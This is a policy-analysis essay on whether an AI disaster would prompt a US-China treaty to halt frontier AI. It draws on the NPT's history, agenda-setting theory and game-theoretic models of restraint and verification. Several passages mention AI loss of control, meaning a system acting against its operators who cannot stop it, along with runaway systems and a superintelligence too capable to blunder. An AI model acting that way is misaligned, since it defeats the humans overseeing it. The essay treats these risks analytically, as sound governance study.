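# Would an AI Catastrophe Lead to an AI Non-Proliferation Treaty?

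## The claim and the treaty it takes as its model

An AI non-proliferation treaty would be a binding agreement among governments to stop dangerous artificial intelligence from spreading, or to stop anyone from building it. No such treaty exists. People who propose one often model it on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Some of them also expect governments to sign only after a catastrophe. On this view, AI would follow the pattern of nuclear weapons, where the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union, and the NPT followed within six years.

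The bluntest version of this expectation comes second-hand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who said on a podcast that the head of one AI company does not expect governments to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Gardels writes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that this executive regards such a disaster as the best case, because otherwise governments would stay out and something larger and perhaps irreversible would happen later. Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV much the same, explaining that such a disaster "would get governments to regulate".

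That remark contains two claims, that governments will not act without a disaster and that they will act after one. A reader can believe the first and doubt the second. The executive was also talking about regulation, which a government can pass on its own, while a treaty needs rivals to agree.

### The argument step by step

A shock is a sudden harmful or frightening event that puts a danger at the top of governments' agendas. A warning shot is a shock that reveals a larger future danger while there is still time to prevent it. The argument needs a warning shot, and it goes like this:

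1. A disaster occurs.
2. Investigators, governments and the public blame it on AI.
3. Rival governments, above all the American and the Chinese, become alarmed about the same danger.
4. Their alarm makes them prefer joint restraint to competition.
5. They agree on a treaty whose terms they can verify, so that each party can check that the others are complying.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that the disaster may never come in a useful form. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all mental tasks). They argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that leaves people time to switch it off. A disaster that people survive would therefore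 probably come from a much weaker system, and it might teach them little about the stronger one.

Attribution is a separate difficulty because it requires establishing both who caused an event and whether AI made a material difference to it. An attacker may have got from a model only what a textbook would have supplied. Two governments can also be equally frightened of different things, one of terrorists and the other of its rival, and fear of a rival is a reason to develop AI faster. Even governments that sincerely want to stop need something that inspectors can find and count.

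A chain of five fairly likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If we take the disaster as given, four steps remain and the chance rises to 41%, but it would be only 13% if each of those steps had a 60% chance. The real steps are surely not equally uncertain, so it makes sense to weigh the evidence for each one separately.

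### The NPT and its bargain

The treaty has eleven short articles, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lists the five countries that qualified: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China.

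Under Article I, these five agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency uses declarations, material accounting and inspections to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards apply to all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, wherever it is. No party may supply such material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The article does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to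 open their own facilities.

Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to exchanging equipment and knowledge. Without inspections, Article IV would undermine Article II, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

In Article VI, every party, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and no limit on warheads. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are.

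Together, the articles set out a trade. A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the bomb and lets inspectors into its civil nuclear industry. In return, it gets access to civil technology and a promise from the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate about their arsenals. It also gets a fair degree of confidence that its neighbours are not building a bomb either, though no article spells out this benefit. The five keep their weapons for the time being and face fewer new competitors.

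The inequality has caused trouble ever since. The treaty has 191 parties, but their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states afterwards that they were wrong to assume others would keep their commitments if they neglected Article VI. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. These four bring the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, which together held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

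A shock can push a state out of a treaty as well as into one, and Iran may be the next to leave the NPT. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iranian lawmakers introduced an urgent bill to withdraw, citing Article X, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. They complained that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear sites from attack. In late November, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would pass such a law as soon as the country's leadership decided on it, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg (2026).

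### What an AI treaty would have to control

Nuclear safeguards track nuclear material. Safeguards for AI would have to track something else. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, make these models.

Developers train a neural network by running vast amounts of text and other data through it, and later by giving it practice tasks, gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs.

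Training takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Developers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. They need data centres full of specialised chips to carry out a run.

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

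*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI chips as the counterpart of uranium in nuclear control. Chips are physical objects, and a government can try to keep track of them. Model weights are much harder to track. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders, whereas very little can stop an openly released model from spreading. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can also easily remove such a model's built-in restrictions. A treaty that tried to control models after their release would be too late for those already public.

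### Three things called AI non-proliferation

The narrowest meaning of non-proliferation is keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the word in roughly this sense, but also apply it to small pariah states. They propose tracking high-end chips and stopping smuggling, protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and having companies detect and block malicious use. None of this requires the great powers to stop building advanced models. To manage rivalry between those powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

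This is also the version that governments have found easiest to discuss. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that he thought the talks would not be taking place if China were ahead. Even this modest plan met suspicion from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who doubted in Semafor's *Debatable* that China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft was a likely result.

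A broader meaning of non-proliferation is keeping the most capable AI from spreading to more states, which is the closest to what the NPT does. One such proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), also includes a bargain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises it as members regulating frontier AI at home and sharing its benefits widely, while jointly restricting supplies to countries that stay out. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, notes that such clubs risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots, a criticism also made of the NPT.

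Governments have so far acted unilaterally to limit the spread of AI. The previous US administration's "diffusion framework" restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a second tier, until President Trump repealed it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how, by July 2026, Washington was using export controls to decide who could use which American models, and China was moving towards closing its own best ones. Each feared that the other would turn its models against it. These measures limit access, but they are part of a competition, and neither side has promised the other anything.

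The most ambitious version of an AI non-proliferation treaty would stop everyone, including those in the lead. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide while leaving other AI development alone. He thinks "pacing" the work, as several company heads have suggested, would do nothing about the threat of extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he says any American ban should come with efforts to prevent and deter such work elsewhere. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* also demands a worldwide ban and rejects export controls and pre-release tests as far too little, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it. The NPT is a poor guide for such a ban because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons, while a ban on superintelligence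 could allow no exceptions. Those who draft these bans instead borrow the NPT's procedures, such as settling the details of inspection in separate agreements, which *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites as a precedent.

A disaster can make a strong case for one of these policies and hardly any for the others. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with an AI model's help, the obvious lesson would be to keep such models from terrorists, and rival governments could both accept it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine how AI companies might use such a disaster to argue for going faster. The companies might say that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must continue and build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Or they might say that the attacker got past the safeguards only because the model wasn't smart enough to notice, and that the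 remedy is a smarter model.

Suppose instead that one government used AI to cripple another's power grid. The victim would want to keep advanced AI from the attacker, but the attacker may be a country whose signature the treaty needs. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to prevent or stop it. If this happened at a leading company, securing the weights and controlling chip exports would not have helped, because the model never left its rightful owner. This kind of event makes the strongest case for a general halt, though officials could still decide that the company had been careless and that better-run ones may continue.

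However, a policy need not closely match the event that prompts it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. They suggest that a small AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments had one ready.

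### Those who fear waiting, and those who refuse

That "if" explains why many supporters of a treaty dislike relying on a shock. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a fantasy that a large enough shock would make the world act sensibly, and they want preparations to start now so that any warning is useful. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot", which implies that at least one has already happened. A former British defence secretary makes a similarly urgent case for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

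At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the US administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out, and that central control in the name of safety invites tyranny, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance*. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would rather not cooperate with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

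Other critics object to the nuclear model itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as an example for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* disagrees, arguing that AI is not itself a weapon and that most of its uses will be commercial. AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, it argues, but so does having more physicists, and nobody regulates physics doctorates as weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* adds that an AI model can't be inspected the way a reactor can, and that chip controls did not stop the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from producing advanced chips for Huawei's phones. Phone chips are weak evidence about the hardware used to train frontier models, but they do show that a determined country looks for substitutes.

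A catastrophe could change a president's mind, but it would not make AI models easier to inspect. Fear alone may also not be enough to produce political agreement. Hatz cites work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and each saw a benefit in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

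## Theory: how a shock could change what rival states choose

### How attention turns into policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon sought to explain why governments act on some problems and neglect others that are just as serious. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy, and the resulting 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, describes three largely independent streams in a political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should fix, often after a major event, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of changes of government, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political support coincide,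 so that large changes can pass.

Specialists often have to write the solution before anyone in power has noticed the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention tends to lurch to another subject before there is time to consider options from scratch. According to the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, Kingdon called people who push a favourite proposal "policy entrepreneurs", and they must have it ready when the window opens. The Evaluation Exchange's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* lists the qualities that help a proposal succeed: technical feasibility, reasonable cost, a fit with decision-makers' values and some public appeal.

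On Kingdon's account, a disaster would probably change very little if nobody had a proposal ready. Cairney and Zahariadis write that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. Getting onto the agenda is easier and takes only two of the three streams, according to The Evaluation Exchange. An AI disaster could therefore dominate the news and the legislature for months without producing a law, let alone a treaty. It could also lead governments to adopt a different proposal, such as tighter export controls, which officials already know how to run and a government can impose without its rival's agreement.

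A focusing event is sudden, rare and harmful, and can reveal future harms as well as present ones. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* analysed the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try to expand the issue or contain it.

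Birkland's work suggests that where no solution is ready, groups would fight over what the event meant. After an AI disaster, some would present it as the first of many and others as one company's blunder. The outcome would depend heavily on which groups were better organised. AI companies have the money to contain the issue, though they might not all try. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for a collective slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

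Kingdon and Birkland mainly explain decisions within one country. A treaty between the United States and China needs policy windows to open in Washington and Beijing at the same time and stay open while diplomats negotiate. A ready proposal therefore matters more for a treaty than for an ordinary law.

### Why a terrible event can fail as a warning

In 2026, supporters of a halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to produce effective action.

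| Condition | What it requires | How a terrible event could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now | Only systems far beyond today's could cause it |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | The dangerous system already exists and nobody can recall it |
| Visceral | People notice it and it makes an impression | The harm stays secret or looks purely technical |
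| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time | Damage builds up slowly and people get used to it |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Everyone had expected something like it for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Investigators cannot tell whether AI mattered |
| Produces backlash | It turns people against further AI development | People demand more AI for defence |
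| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed advocates | Governments reach for something easier |

The list does not include the number of deaths. An attack could kill many people without leaving any trace of AI's role. COVID-19 met the criterion of being visceral, but governments still did surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

Two cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents show that the alarm an attack causes is only loosely related to the damage it does. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations. Drivers queued for petrol, prices jumped and the White House intervened. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but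 it made little lasting impression outside the security world.

A similar attack using AI could meet the visceral condition but not others. Experts have predicted such attacks for years, so many people would not be surprised. Any backlash could also turn into demands for AI-assisted defence or anger at a hostile government.

Some of the conditions also conflict with each other. Analysts will have warned about any event they consider likely, and every warning makes it less of a surprise. The systems able to do the most frightening damage will probably come last, when the least time remains. For reasons like these, the analysis that lists these conditions finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

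However, they do not weight the conditions on their list, and a large enough disaster might not need to be surprising. They also want governments to act now, which gives them a reason to be pessimistic about waiting. Whether or not that pessimism is justified, their argument implies that advocates can work on a response beforehand, because having one available is the only condition that does not depend on the event.

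### A game with two states

Even if a disaster met all eight conditions in both capitals, the two frightened governments would not automatically stop. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers are illustrative. Higher is better, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

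| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that builds them before its opponent can take 2 from that opponent. Both states build, and the resulting standoff leaves each 1 worse off than if neither had built.

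A shock could convince each state that its own racing would lower its payoff by 1.5, perhaps through accidents or loss of control. The payoff from racing alone would then fall from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff from mutual racing would fall from 2 to 0.5. The payoffs for restraint would stay the same.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

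If B restrains, A now does best by restraining too, since 3 beats 2.5. If B races, A still does best by racing, since 0.5 beats 0. There are two stable outcomes, in which neither state can gain by changing course alone: both restrain, or both race.

This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) think global AI competition already looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In their version, part of the "stag" is avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

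The shock has made restraint possible, but neither state knows what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. A's expected payoffs are:

- from restraining: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from racing: 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 2*p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 0.5 + 2*p*, so a state should restrain only if it puts *p*, the chance that the other restrains, at 50% or more. A government that puts it at 40% expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.3 from racing, so it races, even though it is badly frightened and would prefer that both sides stopped.

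The same calculation works for any degree of alarm. If racing lowers a state's payoff by *c*, the state needs a probability of at least 2 − *c* that its rival will restrain before it will do so itself. If *c* is below 1, racing is better even against a rival certain to restrain. If *c* is above 2, the state restrains whatever its rival does and hardly needs a treaty. The argument that catastrophe will lead to a treaty therefore depends on a middle range of fear, in which each government would stop if it could rely on the other to do the same.

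Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point without algebra, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other.

Inspections would raise *p* and also lower the *p* that a state needs to choose restraint. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a state that races in secret, early enough for its rival to start racing again. A state that cheats on an honest partner now expects 1.5 instead of 2.5, because half the time it ends up in a mutual race. The honest partner expects 0.25 instead of 0. With these payoffs, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* passes one in seven, or about 14%. Inspections that miss half of all cheating would still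 make a large difference, provided they catch the other half early enough.

### When the shock makes leading more valuable

The argument so far has considered only how a shock makes racing look more dangerous. But a disaster also demonstrates what AI can do. A government that has watched AI disable a power grid may well conclude that whoever leads in AI will be able to disable everything else.

If the shock reduces the payoff from racing by the same 1.5 but also raises the value of racing alone by 1, racing alone yields 3.5, which beats the 3 from mutual restraint. Mutual racing still beats restraining alone, so racing is again better whatever the rival does. Both states race and get 0.5 each, down from 2 before the disaster.

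Any rise above 0.5 is enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma, and a rise of just 0.25 lifts the confidence a state needs from 50% to 67%. Fear of falling behind also raises the required confidence. If the disaster lowers the payoff from restraining alone from 0 to −1, and the other payoffs stay as they were after the first shock, the state needs 75% confidence.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result with a series of more elaborate models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side ends up sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide makes the competition worse, as does adding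 the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Repeated play also makes it worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. Conditions that could support cooperation on non-proliferation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

A shock could strengthen either set of beliefs, and official statements suggest that US leaders already value the prize highly. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation leading in AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Someone who believes this will place a high value on racing while the rival holds back. A government that thought the prize very large and the risks small might even prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. It would then have no interest in any inspection scheme.

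The backlash condition matters because two disasters with the same death toll can push governments in opposite directions, depending on whether people come away fearing AI or fearing that they have too little of it.

### Is restraint already the rational choice?

If racing is already dangerous enough, states don't need a catastrophe to change the payoffs. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the legal forum Just Security in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues more cautiously that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, and treats whether those conditions exist today as a separate question.

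For restraint to be rational now in the game above, racing must already lower each state's own payoff by at least 1, and each state must have enough confidence in the other. The game also assumes that the two states are equally alarmed and equally placed. Any of these conditions might not hold.

Chan argues that Chinese leaders worry less than American AI companies do about AI threatening humanity's existence. They worry more about deepfakes of politicians, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. Chinese companies believe that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, partly because they have less compute, and policymakers seem to agree.

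Suppose American officials put the harm they expect from racing at 1.5 and Chinese officials put it at 0.5. China's payoff is then 3.5 if it races alone and 1.5 if both countries race, so it races whatever the United States does. American officials who understand this should race too, however frightened they are. A shock would help most if it alarmed the less worried side, and Chan thinks cyberattacks and runaway systems are the dangers both countries could come to fear.

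The two countries are also unequally placed, because the United States is ahead. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers could then reach transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance between them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint is worth only 2 to China instead of 3, China does better by racing whatever the United States does, even after the shock. Salib therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions. In the game, a penalty for racing worth more than half a point would make restraint China's best reply to American restraint.

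America could also lose less by restraining itself because it is ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American companies' models and methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to learn from. On this view, the United States would get more than 0 for restraining alone. If it got as much as 0.5, an alarmed American government would lose nothing by restraining, whatever it expected China to do. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate. That strengthens the case for restraint but weakens the case that a treaty must come first.

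The hardest assumption to defend is confidence in the other side. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further and say they think Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials will make American companies comply. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. If they are right, a Chinese signature should not raise *p*. At a *p* of 20%, an alarmed American government would expect a payoff of 0.6 from restraining and 0.9 from racing.

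Their historical comparison supports inspections at least as much as it counts against a treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, reply to this kind of doubt by arguing that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether they are right matters a great deal, because in this simple game good verification can substitute for a catastrophe. With the original payoffs, no catastrophe, and inspectors who have a 75% chance of catching a cheat in time, a state needs 50% confidence in its rival, exactly what it needed after the shock with no inspections.

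RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines what such verification would need. In its model, each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying. So restraint can fail even when both sides want it, if one doubts that the other will make itself transparent. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater would suffer too, but deterring a state that simply wants to reach AGI first requires detection.

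Detection also deters cheating only if there is time to punish the cheat afterward. As rivals come to believe that AGI is close, they expect to have less of that time, so the threat of punishment deters less. A disaster that convinced both governments that AGI was nearly here would make them more afraid of racing, but it would also make inspections less useful for preventing a race.

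## The nuclear record: which shocks led to which agreements

The first nuclear shock was also the largest. The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. The NPT didn't open for signature until almost 23 years later, which suggests that a catastrophe alone is not enough to produce a treaty soon afterwards.

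### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Hatz cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally look naive. The most developed was a plan that a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wrote for the US government in early 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. Inspection would have been fairly simple because no country could have its own enrichment plant, so inspectors who found one would not have needed to work out what it was for.

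President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the US Energy Department history on OSTI, Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added it, calling in a speech on 14 June 1946 for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union had joined a United Nations in which it held a veto, as Los Alamos National Laboratory points out, and it insisted on keeping that veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

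The order of the steps was just as much of a problem. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while its rival was still armed. The Soviets proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls, but Truman would not disarm without guarantees. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began a new series of nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll.

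The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council ended it. Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the failure to Cold War rivalry and to Stalin, who it says was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on it, although the first Soviet test was more than two years away, in August 1949. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A fairer plan might have succeeded if the unequal terms were the obstacle, but not if Stalin simply wanted the bomb. The evidence fits both explanations, and both were probably true.

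The atomic bombings of 1945 increased fear of an arms race, but they also showed how valuable the bomb was and gave states more reason to seek a lead. Less than two weeks after Nagasaki, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet project under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD (the Soviet interior ministry).

### What came before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and what came after

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for 13 days the two countries were close to nuclear war. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

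The Cuban Missile Crisis was a nearly ideal warning shot. It was sudden and terrifying, its cause was clear, few people died, and both governments still had time to act. The NPT came later, but many other events happened in between, and several important steps towards the treaty came before the crisis, so it is hard to tell how much the crisis contributed.

| Date | Event | Timing relative to the crisis |
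|---|---|---|
| October 1958 | Ireland proposes UN action against the spread of nuclear weapons | 4 years before |
| December 1961 | The UN General Assembly unanimously adopts an Irish resolution calling for a treaty | 10 months before |
| August 1962 | The Soviet ambassador tells Washington that West Germany is the main obstacle to a treaty | 2 months before |
| October 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis | |
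| December 1962 | Kennedy offers missiles to Britain, and soon afterwards to France | 2 months after |
| June 1963 | The superpowers agree to set up a hotline | 8 months after |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the partial test ban | 9 months after |
| October 1964 | China tests its first nuclear bomb | 2 years after |
| November 1964 | President Johnson appoints the Gilpatric Committee on nuclear proliferation | 2 years after |
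| February 1967 | Latin American states sign the Treaty of Tlatelolco, banning nuclear weapons from the region | 4 years after |
| August 1967 | The superpowers present identical drafts of the NPT | nearly 5 years after |
| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature | nearly 6 years after |

The idea of a non-proliferation treaty predated the crisis. The Irish resolution of 1961 already contained the central exchange of the NPT, in which nuclear states would agree not to hand over control of their weapons and other states would agree not to make or acquire them. In June of that year, Kennedy warned Khrushchev that without a test ban there might be ten or even fifteen nuclear powers within a few years.

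The crisis influenced the hotline more than any other agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev had spent hours waiting for each other's messages while their forces were on alert, and a direct link between the capitals solved that problem. The hotline also didn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. It was a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities.

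Fear after the Cuban missile crisis helped to complete the partial test ban, which was already well advanced in negotiation, but it did not make the Soviet Union accept inspectors. Fallout from atmospheric tests had frightened people throughout the 1950s, according to the history magazine Origins, and the two superpowers and Britain had been negotiating a ban since 1958. The talks had stalled over the inspections needed to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted an agreement badly enough to leave the disputed part out. The treaty, which the US Senate approved by 80 votes to 19, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground because the Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspections, according to Council for a Livable World, and underground testing continued for decades.

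Latin America offers better evidence that a near-disaster can lead to a treaty. Brazil was already promoting a nuclear-free zone in the region when the Cuban missile crisis began. In April 1963, the presidents of Brazil, Mexico and three other countries announced that they were ready to sign an agreement to create one, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco followed in 1967. However, none of these countries had nuclear weapons, so they were giving up only the option of acquiring them. Cuba itself did not sign until 1995.

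### Two frightened years without a treaty

Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, reviews the declassified record and finds that American policy mostly did not change in the months after the crisis. This is evidence against the idea that the crisis turned the United States towards a non-proliferation treaty.

The obstacle was the Multilateral Force (MLF), a planned NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that European allies would help to control. President Eisenhower had proposed the idea, hoping it would lead to an independent European nuclear force. Kennedy wanted a firm American veto and saw the plan largely as a way to keep West Germany from building its own bomb. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to give West Germany nuclear weapons, and Soviet diplomats said repeatedly that they would not sign a non-proliferation treaty while the plan survived.

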